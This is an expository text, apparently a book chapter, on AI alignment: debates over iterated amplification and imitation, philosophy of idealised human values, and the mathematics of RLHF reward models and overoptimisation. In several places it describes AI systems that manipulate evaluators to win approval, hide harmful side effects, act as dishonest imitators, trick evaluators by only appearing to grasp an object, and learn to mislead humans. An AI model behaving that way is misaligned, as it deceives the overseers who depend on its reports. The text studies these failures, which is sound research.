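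Even if people can split a problem successfully, the combined system might not reflect their intentions. Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2018 critique that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published with Christiano's replies. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which an English speaker follows rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room can converse in Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand the language. If the room orders a meal, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Similarly, good people who each do a small part of a calculation can't prevent it from causing harm if none of them understands it.

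As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each worker would have only one day, because a month of work from each person would provide too few training examples. He imagined workers who know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and questioned how they could use Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. They might follow the steps of a program without understanding it, but then they couldn't tell whether it served a good purpose.

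Christiano replied that his argument did not assume that good parts make a good whole. He thought systems become misaligned through particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that do not optimise in these ways, combine them in ways that add ability without adding a harmful search, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could create such a search by accident, and that amplification would then fail. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

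Yudkowsky also questioned whether the loop would keep improving without an outside measure of success. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves get better for a while if it runs for longer. Someone could train a copy to predict its later moves, run the copy for longer, and repeat. If the original network's judgement stops improving with more time, this process can't improve it further, because the training includes no information about who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. His reply depends on the considered-judgement reading, or at least on considered judgement being close to the target.

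In the same year, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. *Prize for probable problems* includes a winning entry by Eric Langlois about workers who see only small pieces of a message. Langlois argued that the whole tree might still be vulnerable to manipulation, even though this restriction should protect each worker. Hackers can sometimes make a program do almost anything by controlling the order in which parts of its existing code run. A carefully designed question might similarly lead a tree of honest workers through a harmful calculation. William Saunders added that workers who see so little may find it harder to notice the attack.

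### Exact and inexact imitation

Yudkowsky was most interested in the imitation part of Christiano's proposal. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Training a system to earn a reward provides no such guarantee. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. They can easily test whether the program works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would not write a program that secretly did this.

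In practice, an imitation will be inexact, and Yudkowsky argued that the type of error matters. If the copy differs from the person only by being slightly less intelligent, most of the guarantee remains. If the copy is only good enough that people can't tell it from the person, it could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

He also thought that imitating a person faithfully might require more ability than that person has. For example, building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games scholars can't tell from his. A system that can imitate people this well could therefore be dangerous before anyone has used it to build something safe.

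Yudkowsky estimated how hard it would be to catch a dishonest imitator by comparing its predictions with real people. Suppose it predicts a person accurately, except that it reserves a one-in-a-million chance for a harmful message that the person would never send. Its probability for every real message is then very slightly too low. After $n$ comparisons, the evidence has reduced its odds against an honest imitator by a factor of

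$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \approx e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$$

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons. If each comparison takes a person a day of thought, the total is roughly 19,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could work with a small fixed number of samples for each bad imitator, but he had become pessimistic about the wider plan of training many imitators and removing the dishonest ones.

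He also agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and that his approach could not depend on it. He hoped to rely on what he called informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer could inspect a weaker system's reasoning and recognise harmful side effects. He wanted ways to find the situations in which a system was most likely to behave badly. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He accepted Yudkowsky's points as real difficulties, but thought many of them applied equally to other approaches.

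Informed oversight depends on assistance making people better at finding a system's mistakes. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people with assistance corrected fewer mistakes. But they had no access to the AI's internal reasoning, so the result does not rule out the kind of help Christiano had in mind.

### Alignment in new circumstances

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences, disputed that each round could "preserve alignment". He argued that nearly every system acts in people's interests only in certain circumstances. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't control who sends or receives messages. Training may well produce a new system that is as safe as the old one on the same tasks and with the same powers. But amplification is meant to build systems that do more, so safety on the old tasks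 is not enough.

A helper may also need to know the wider situation to judge even a small task. Armstrong asked whether an AI should kill a pigeon. The answer depends on whether the bird is the last male passenger pigeon or a common pigeon in a city with too many. Giving every helper the full context would remove the benefit of dividing the work. Listing every possible trade-off in advance would require the complete account of human values that amplification is supposed to make unnecessary.

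Armstrong also described how a harmless-looking habit of H's could create pressure to manipulate H. Suppose H asks several helpers for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. The next system learns to produce whatever satisfies H fastest. After a few more rounds, the helpers may be better at persuading H than at planning. The process optimises for H's approval even though H never gives a numerical rating.

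Christiano responds to this kind of criticism, as he did for act-based agents, by arguing that a system can help the user and keep the user in control without a complete set of human values. Alignment researchers call this corrigibility. But Wei Dai won the largest award in Christiano's competition, partly for arguing that a system might have difficulty learning corrigibility from small pieces of work.

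Armstrong doubted that corrigibility would be enough, because people's values are incomplete and often conflict. H depends on summaries from the helpers, and even a truthful summary can influence which value H puts first. H may also settle a conflict while forgetting another value that matters just as much. Armstrong saw more promise in a limited version, in which a person uses a few rounds of amplification to work on defining human values, rather than relying on the process to define them along the way.

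## Can careful human judgement be wrong about human values?

HCH and iterated amplification both rely on what a person would conclude with more time and help. More time and help are a good remedy for hasty judgement, but they may not be enough if people can think carefully and still be wrong about what matters.

Suppose Ruth promised her dying father that she would never sell his orchard. Years later, a friend argues that the promise no longer binds her, because nobody can harm the dead. Ruth accepts this argument after a week of thought but rejects it after a year. An AI system managing her affairs would sell the orchard if it relied on her judgement after a week, and keep it if it waited a year. No record can show whether the promise still binds her, in the way that a company's records can show when a bridge opened.

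### Wei Dai's comparison with machine learning

In 2018 Wei Dai argued that human values may have the same weaknesses as machine-learned classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier can be accurate on inputs like its training examples and fail on unfamiliar ones, a problem called distributional shift. It can also fail on an adversarial example, an input designed to fool it, such as a photo with changes too small for a person to notice. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgements to be different, so they may be sensible in familiar situations and close to random elsewhere.

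If careful human judgement can be wrong about human values, an AI system could corrupt its users' values while sincerely trying to help. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent entertainment far more addictive than any existing game. While searching for what someone likes most, it might find an option that exploits a flaw in their judgement. It might also answer a request for moral advice with an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

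Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. An attacker can easily check whether a target has adopted the intended values, so an AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error. Defence is harder, because nobody has a clear test for telling manipulation from useful discussion. Someone who is sure of their values can tell their AI to block any message that might change those values, but someone who is unsure would lose conversations that might improve their views.

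Rohin Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed because people can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a situation is misleading their intuitions. He expected quick value judgements to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but wasn't convinced the same was true of explicit reasoning.

Dai replied that explicit reasoning might reach the right answers given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but that it can often be wrong before then. Perhaps only people who are unusually good at it would reach them. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both may be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and people are sometimes so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that this safeguard had already failed against other humans in cults and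 Nazism, and expected it to fail more often against stronger optimisation.

Shah agreed that people are probably vulnerable to persuasive but wrong arguments. But he thought people differed from classifiers, because human reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples fool classifiers with inputs very close to their training data. The remaining disagreement was about how common such human errors are and how close to ordinary situations they occur, and neither side had measurements that could settle it.

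The writer cousin_it, who had warned against black boxes, thought that reflection was dangerous and that instincts were the safety check. If someone's grand theory of society required killing a whole class of people, their gut feeling that this is wrong would be more reliable than the theory. Dai replied with a case for which instinct has prepared no one, in which a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. It is unclear whether the player may shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical creatures are living in another copy. Keeping the game running isn't necessarily safe either, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai later concluded that instinct and reflection should each be used to check the other. Ruth might feel that selling the orchard would betray her father, and it is hard to know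 in advance whether that feeling is a bias or a warning.

Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, by the standards of the idealised selves they would endorse. He asked what comparing people to machine-learning systems added, since the remedies for the two seemed quite different. Dai said the comparison called for much more distrust of human behaviour. Before making it, Dai had pictured human errors as something like software bugs that appear in rare cases. Afterwards, Dai thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly all around it.

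Christiano's remedies include research on how to deliberate well and on what corrupts people's values, AI systems that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and safer default settings for potentially manipulative technology. He distinguished between the people who train an AI system and the people who later use it. Developers can select and train the first group to make fewer mistakes, but they can't replace the users with better judges, because the system is supposed to help the users get what they really want.

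Dai proposed a hybrid design in which the AI's final goal refers to idealised people. These might be computer emulations of real people, living in a safe and familiar environment and meeting new ideas only when they were ready. Running the emulations would take too much computing power, so the AI would use what it learned from actual people as evidence of what the idealised ones would conclude. If the actual people became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them.

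Shah first objected that people in a situation may understand it better than people considering it from a distance. His example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding as an interrogation method until he underwent it himself. Shah withdrew the objection once he understood that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought important. A more serious drawback is that Dai wanted the AI to resist attempts by actual people to change its final goal. This protects Ruth if somebody has manipulated her, but she can't correct the AI if its designers chose the wrong idealisation.

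### If values are the ground truth, how can they be wrong?

One commenter questioned whether adversarial examples for values make sense. When a classifier labels a doctored photo of a cat as a dog, it is wrong because the photo shows a cat. But the AI is supposed to serve a person's values, so there seems to be no separate standard that those values could fail to match. A person's values might be inconsistent or keep changing, but the commenter thought these were different problems.

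Dai had no formal answer, but had an intuition that our values make sense only in a limited range of situations, and that it would be a mistake to treat their random behaviour elsewhere as what we really want. The commenter replied that every basic value is arbitrary in one sense, because a value that rests on a further reason isn't basic. Faced with two completely alien situations, the commenter would expect to be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random, though even a random ranking couldn't be wrong by its own standard. If someone then persuaded the commenter to prefer one, the argument would probably have changed the commenter's beliefs about the situations, not the underlying values.

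Dai gave several reasons to think some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Dai also suggested that people value things as they picture them, so a mistake in the picture can mislead them. Many ineffective charities may succeed by exploiting the part of the mind that estimates how much our actions help others. Philosophical reasoning might also show that there is a right way to extend our more trustworthy values to new cases, or that morality is objective.

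These replies appeal to different standards. The charity donor made a factual mistake. Even someone who thinks values can't be wrong can accept this, because the donor wanted to help and didn't. The cosmic ray example gives a reason to doubt a value because of where it came from, though an accident could also leave someone with a good value. Only the last reply implies that a value itself could be mistaken even when the person has all the facts and nobody has interfered. The commenter's challenge is strongest against that claim, which Dai offered as a possibility for philosophy to investigate.

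A later commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, nobody can solve the problem. If they can, the commenter argued, there is no problem, because their complete values already include the correction and an AI that models them accurately will respect it. The second half of this argument leaves out how long people may take to find the mistake. Ruth may be able to find the flaw in her friend's argument, but if this takes her a year, she could sell the orchard before then.

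### People as the source of information about human values

The same question came up under a December 2024 post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind about using AI to help people oversee AI. Developers can give human raters an assistant that points out flaws in an answer, or they can have people and AI systems rate separately and use whichever rating is likely to be more reliable for each item. Bridgers and colleagues argue that people will still be needed as AI improves, partly because people are "definitionally" more accurate than AI about human values.

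A reader objected that treating human judgement as ground truth is convenient for easy questions but fails on hard ones. People answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. They might even endorse a decision process that isn't human, which would be a paradox if people were always accurate about their values.

Bridgers replied that people can misjudge their own values, for instance under time pressure. She agreed that the word "accuracy" may have been misleading and suggested the wording "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values" instead. The reader accepted this version.

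This wording fits the view that human judgement is evidence about human values better than the view that it defines them. People could be our only source of information about human values and still misreport them, just as the only witness to an accident can misremember it.

Bridgers also made a stronger claim, which partly defines what it means to be in line with human values. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even in the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. This gives people a veto, but it doesn't imply that every action somebody endorses is in line with human values. After a week Ruth endorses selling, and after a year she endorses keeping, so the veto rules out neither unless "the best conditions" is defined more exactly.

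They also disagreed about what to do with inconsistent answers. Bridgers recommended better conditions for making judgements, such as deliberation among people from different cultures, incentives to think carefully, and help from AI in countering biases. For example, people might answer questions about their values, and an AI could turn the answers into a draft constitution for itself. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI would challenge any criticism that contradicted their earlier answers. The reader thought a single scale of accuracy couldn't deal with people whose conclusions depend on what they happen to read or how someone frames an argument, and that snap judgements might be an important part of being human. The reader preferred to look for an account of human values that holds up despite people's inconsistency and disagreement.

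The reader added that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a review committee would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were right without consulting people, and warned that an AI might behave differently once it was in use. Regular meetings would help catch bad predictions, but they wouldn't show whether the committee's decisions were wrong.

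Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, later found that combining human and AI ratings worked better for fact-checking than using either alone. They could measure this because the truth of a factual claim doesn't depend on who rates it. To run the same test on Ruth's promise, researchers would first need to know the correct answer.

### Values that depend on responses

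Philosophers call a property response-dependent if having it consists in producing a certain response in certain observers. Colour is a common example. On one view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight. Someone who calls it black under a green lamp is wrong. So people's responses can define a standard that an individual response fails to meet.

The philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, similarly proposed that something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis pointed out that anyone who accepts this still has to say what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. He called the theory subjective because it explains value through our attitudes, but he denied that it makes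 whatever we think about value automatically true.

Lewis was less comfortable with another apparent consequence of his theory, that different things would have been values if people had been disposed to value different things. He said the theory doesn't quite imply this, but comes "too close for comfort".

In his part of the original symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith explained why such theories are attractive. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, and people who judge an act to be right normally have some motive to do it. Motives seem to require desires, but a belief doesn't normally guarantee a desire. The connection between judgement and motive is easier to understand if the belief that an act is right is a belief about what one would favour under suitable conditions.

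Smith mentioned several related views, including the ideal observer theory that Roderick Firth defended in 1952. It holds, roughly, that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. This observer has no special attachment to Ruth's father or his orchard, so an account based on what Ruth herself would value under ideal conditions could give a different answer, even if both used the same facts.

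All these views face a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, two people could agree that ideal judges always favour what is good, but disagree about whether the judges detect what is good or make it good by favouring it.

### Enoch's objection to idealisation

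Most philosophers who explain value through desires appeal to idealised desires, because people often want things that would not benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, although he would love it.

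David Enoch challenged this practice in his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*. If you use an old watch to tell the time, it makes sense to replace its battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would have no such reason to replace it. Enoch argued that correcting someone's desires makes sense in the same way only if there is already a fact about what is good for that person. A philosopher who thinks that desires create that fact can naturally appeal to people's actual desires, but these give the wrong answer about the sweetheart. Idealised desires give better answers, but the philosopher then has no good reason to idealise.

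Enoch considered several possible reasons. Getting the right answers isn't enough, because one could construct many theories that do so. Lewis had pointed out that we ordinarily trust our desires more when we can vividly imagine what an option would be like. Enoch replied that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

Enoch conceded that his argument doesn't defeat one approach, in which a philosopher argues that our ordinary ideas about value are partly confused and recommends a revised version that keeps the useful parts. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of idealised desires, including Lewis, present their theories in this spirit, so the exception covers many of Enoch's targets.

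Sobel also thinks Enoch overlooked the most obvious reason to idealise, which is that people need to know what an option would be like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between samples and make sure toothpaste wasn't affecting the first one. The test can be double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards a favoured result. These precautions improve the taster's information about each flavour, and they make sense even if the best flavour for her is just the one she likes most. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to produce certain answers would be unlikely to make a fully informed person the judge, because it is so hard to know what such a person would want.

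Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, rejected this defence. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides missed that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory. He thinks subjectivism itself requires some idealisation, but not in the usual way.

Sobel's reply is persuasive about ice cream and pineapple but less helpful for Ruth, who may know exactly what selling the orchard would be like. She is unsure whether anyone can wrong the dead, and experiencing both options won't tell her. Sobel limits his argument to what is good for a person, although he believes it also extends to reasons for action. His argument supports giving Ruth more information and experience, but it doesn't explain why a year's thought should count for more than a week's if she learns nothing new about either option.

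### Choosing which idealised self to trust

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith had long considered this his best guess about the nature of ethics, but had come to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. The paper discusses the difficulties of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

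Each could arise in Ruth's case. If she asks which idealised version of herself to trust, she has to answer using her present values, which the idealised version was supposed to correct. Different versions may also disagree. A Ruth who spent the year with philosophers might decide to sell, while one who spent it working in the orchard might not. And if she keeps waiting to discover what her ideal self would want, she may be avoiding a decision only she can make.

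An idealised self might also become too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagined choosing between the favourite world of a vastly enhanced version of himself and a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies seemed fairly safe, because he could see their appeal. Deferring to the enhanced version would mean giving his own views about good procedures more weight than his own views about good outcomes, and he saw no clear reason to do that.

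He concludes that people can make mistakes about how to achieve what they already value, and that they can decide how much authority to give to various processes and imagined advisers. But he thinks they can't always defer to the person they would become in ideal conditions, and sometimes have to decide for themselves who to be.

Christiano, whose own proposals rely on idealised judgement, agreed that it doesn't work as a definition of goodness. He saw it, like his 2012 proposal, as a useful heuristic for people with more urgent problems than philosophy. They could improve their situation in small steps, with each improved version choosing the next. He expected the heuristic to become much less useful once the most obvious problems were gone, because people would then face hard questions about which idealisation was best. He added that even the early steps involve value judgements, because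 people's desires conflict and a step may favour some over others.

Dai compared the view to defining mathematical truth as whatever an idealised version of you would believe about mathematics. That definition might have been a reasonable stopgap when people understood mathematics less well, but there are now more direct accounts. Dai suggested that idealised values may be a similar stopgap until someone understands morality better. Carlsmith once thought so too, because careful reflection seemed the best method available whatever morality turned out to be. He changed his mind because he no longer believed that "careful reflection" refers to one definite procedure.

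### Ruth's two judgements

The positions disagree about what would make one of Ruth's judgements an error, and about how much someone has to know to find it.

| Position | What counts as an error | What someone needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Her current judgement is the standard | Nothing, as long as she holds the judgement | Only what she thinks now |
| There is an independent fact about the promise | Whichever judgement gets that fact wrong, even if it is the later one | Whether her way of thinking tends to find such facts |
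| Dai | A judgement that comes from manipulation, or from a situation her values can't handle | Who and what influenced her, and how unfamiliar the question was |
| Lewis | A judgement that differs from what she and people like her would value under ideal conditions | Which conditions are ideal, and how close she came to them |
| Sobel | A preference that rests on a false idea of what selling or keeping would be like | What she didn't know or hadn't experienced each time |
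| Carlsmith | A mistake about how to achieve what she already values, or a departure from a process she has chosen to trust | What she values, and which processes she has given authority |

Only the first position lets a developer treat Ruth entirely as a black box. For the others, it matters what happened during the year. If she noticed that her friend had moved from "the dead can't feel harm" to "nobody can wrong the dead" without justifying the step, most of these positions give her a reason to trust the later judgement. If her brother, who wants to keep the orchard, made her feel guilty every time they met, her later judgement is poor evidence, although it could still be correct. She may also have grown to love the orchard and now want to keep it whatever she thinks about promises. In that case her values changed, and she may not have been mistaken at either time.

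In all three cases, she accepts the argument after a week and rejects it after a year. A system that receives only these two answers can't tell the cases apart. It could ask why she changed her mind, and if she named a specific flaw in the argument, other people could check it. Her account of her own motives would be harder to rely on, since experiments on choice blindness show that people sometimes give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

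## Learned reward models: turning comparisons into a score

Unlike Ruth, who could explain why she changed her mind, evaluators who help train AI systems often get no chance to explain their choices, because developers record only which of two outputs the evaluator preferred. Developers fit a reward model to many of these choices, and RLHF then uses that model to train the system.

### A backflip and a robot hand

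*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward model learned from comparisons can teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a simulated robot's backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

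The robot practised earning a high predicted reward while a program sent pairs of clips to the person and the reward model adjusted to fit all the choices so far. The person had to keep judging as the robot's behaviour changed. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies.

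For some goals, the person's choices are a reasonable definition of success. In a racing game that rewards overtaking, the researchers taught an agent to stay level with the other cars simply because they wanted to see that.

The definition fails for another robot that OpenAI describes. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators judged flat images, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so the reward model learned to reward the appearance of a grasp.

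More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because most people would make the same mistake. OpenAI gave evaluators better evidence about the same target by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let them judge depth. It described the robot's earlier behaviour as tricking the evaluators. That description makes sense because whether a hand is holding an object doesn't depend on how it looks. If evaluators' judgments defined success, the robot would have been succeeding until the lines appeared. Later work on evaluators with partial information covers this kind of failure more generally.

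### From comparisons to a score

The reward model gives each output a score $r$. The standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

This is the logistic rule from the cake example with a rationality of 1. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal. If A leads by one point, it predicts that evaluators will choose A 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. For a video clip, $r$ is the sum of the rewards for each moment in it.

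The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions, so developers can set the zero point wherever they like.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the program calculates a loss, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen output preferred to rejected output})$$

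Suppose the model scores A two points above B. The loss is 0.13 if the evaluator chooses A and 2.13 if she chooses B, in which case training pushes the scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the evaluator could not compare. They used comparisons because people found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

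In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries with high scores. People preferred its summaries to those of a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written ones.

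Their reward also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ is a summary, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to that summary. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and training has made a summary 100 times more likely, the penalty is $0.5 \times \log 100$, or about 2.3 points. The penalty encourages the model to keep producing varied summaries and keeps them similar to the ones used to train the reward model.

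Stiennon and colleagues explicitly defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired other people because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. In an earlier project, evaluators had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this time the researchers trained the evaluators and monitored how often the evaluators agreed with them. The reward model was therefore a proxy for evaluators who were themselves a proxy for the researchers.

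### How the formula treats disagreement

In the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues checked, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula models such disagreement as noise around a single score. If 73% of people choose A over B, it gives A a score about one point higher and treats the other 27% of choices as chance.

But the same figure would result if 73% of people always preferred A and the rest always preferred B. A third answer can reveal the difference. Suppose 73% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and everyone else ranks them C, B, A. Then 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. To match the first two results, the formula requires a gap of one point between A and B and another between B and C, so it predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. No set of scores fits all three results. The fitted scores will be a compromise,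 and the system will learn to give the answers the majority prefers.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This allows for lapses of attention but still treats errors as random. An evaluator who consistently prefers confident answers isn't making random errors, so neither assumption corrects for her preference.

### What unlimited comparisons recover

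Suppose that the evaluator from the question-answering example now compares answers instead of rating them. The score behind her choices is

$$r(A) = q(A) + c(A)$$

where $q$ is the quality she perceives, and $c$ is 1 if the answer sounds confident and 0 if it doesn't. She gives the confident answer with the wrong date for the bridge a score of 8, and the cautious answer with the right date a score of 7. If her choices follow the formula, she picks the wrong date 73% of the time.

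The company can ask her to compare the two as often as it likes. If she chooses A in a proportion $p$ of an unlimited number of comparisons, the loss is smallest when the model predicts exactly $p$, which requires

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{p}{1-p} = q(A) - q(B) + c(A) - c(B)$$

For the bridge, the result is one point. The observed proportion will typically be about four percentage points away from 73% after 100 comparisons, and within about 0.04 percentage points after a million. More data makes the company more certain that the answer with the wrong date deserves the higher score. With enough comparisons of other answers, the reward model learns $q + c$ exactly, apart from the arbitrary zero point, so it models the evaluator without error and includes all of her bias.

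Choosing the best of many drafts makes the bias more visible. Suppose that the perceived quality of a draft is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9, and that half of all drafts sound confident whatever their quality. A cautious draft can never score above 9. A confident draft scores above 9 if its quality is above 8, and the chance that any one draft is both confident and this good is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{18}$. If at least one of the $n$ drafts meets this condition, the winner is certain to be confident. Otherwise the two kinds are about equally likely to win, so

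$$P(\text{winner sounds confident}) \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^n$$

| Number of drafts | Chance that the winner sounds confident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

The bonus only slightly lowers the average quality of the draft chosen from 100, from 8.9 to 8.8. A fixed bonus of one point can never make the system choose a draft more than one point worse than the best available. But nearly every answer now sounds sure, so users no longer see any sign of doubt. The answers may also be less accurate, because the one-point limit applies to quality as the evaluator perceives it, and she can't tell which date is right. There would be no such limit if the bonus kept growing the more confident a draft sounded.

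Reinforcement learning with a penalty has a similar effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. Suppose a confident and a cautious answer are equally good and were equally likely before training, but the confident one gets a bonus of 1 in reward. The trained system then gives the confident answer 73% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 88% with $\lambda = 0.5$, and more than 99% with $\lambda = 0.2$. A stronger penalty reduces the effect of the bonus, but also that of real differences in quality.

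Real reward models seem to penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with emphatic wording and −1.86 for hedged ones. The RLHF-trained models it examined used more emphatic expressions than hedges, while models without that training used more hedges.

A single score can also hide how little some faults affect it. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of people to rate answers overall and another to mark specific errors, then calculated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Training a system on such ratings therefore discourages refusals more than factual errors.

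### How far optimisation can go

Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human evaluators, found simple formulas for the rise and fall of its score as a system optimised against a smaller one. They measured the system's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the average of the logarithm in the penalty above. Choosing the best of $n$ drafts gives

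$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so even a large increase in $n$ moves the system only slightly further. A thousand drafts correspond to a distance of 2.4, and 60,000 to a distance of 3.2. The large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ the damage from further optimisation. Both numbers depend on the method and on the smaller reward model. With the best-of-$n$ formula, the score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

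Larger reward models reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than guessing. The penalty for drifting did not noticeably raise the score a system could reach at a given distance. It worked like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early helps only if developers know where the peak is, and they can't find it using the reward model they are optimising, because its score keeps rising.

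If the smaller model's errors were only the bell-shaped noise in the earlier formula, the large model's score would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length even when answers become far too long.

Overoptimisation also occurs when developers leave out the reward model. Direct alignment methods fit a language model to the comparisons without training a separate model to score outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

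Aouad and colleagues also tested the effect of noise by randomising the choices so that about a third differed from their large reward model's ranking. The achievable gain still grew with the number of comparisons in roughly the same way. More data can therefore compensate for random error on that scale, but not for the confidence bonus.

All three studies used a language model as the standard of success. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges and saw a similar pattern. As training raised the reward model's score, people liked the summaries more at first, then less as the score kept rising. But this study also leaves out the gap between the evaluators and the target, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with the robot hand.

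### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

To measure that gap, researchers need tasks on which they can check the evaluators' judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the other, the model wrote a program, and the researchers ran a full set of tests to determine whether it worked.

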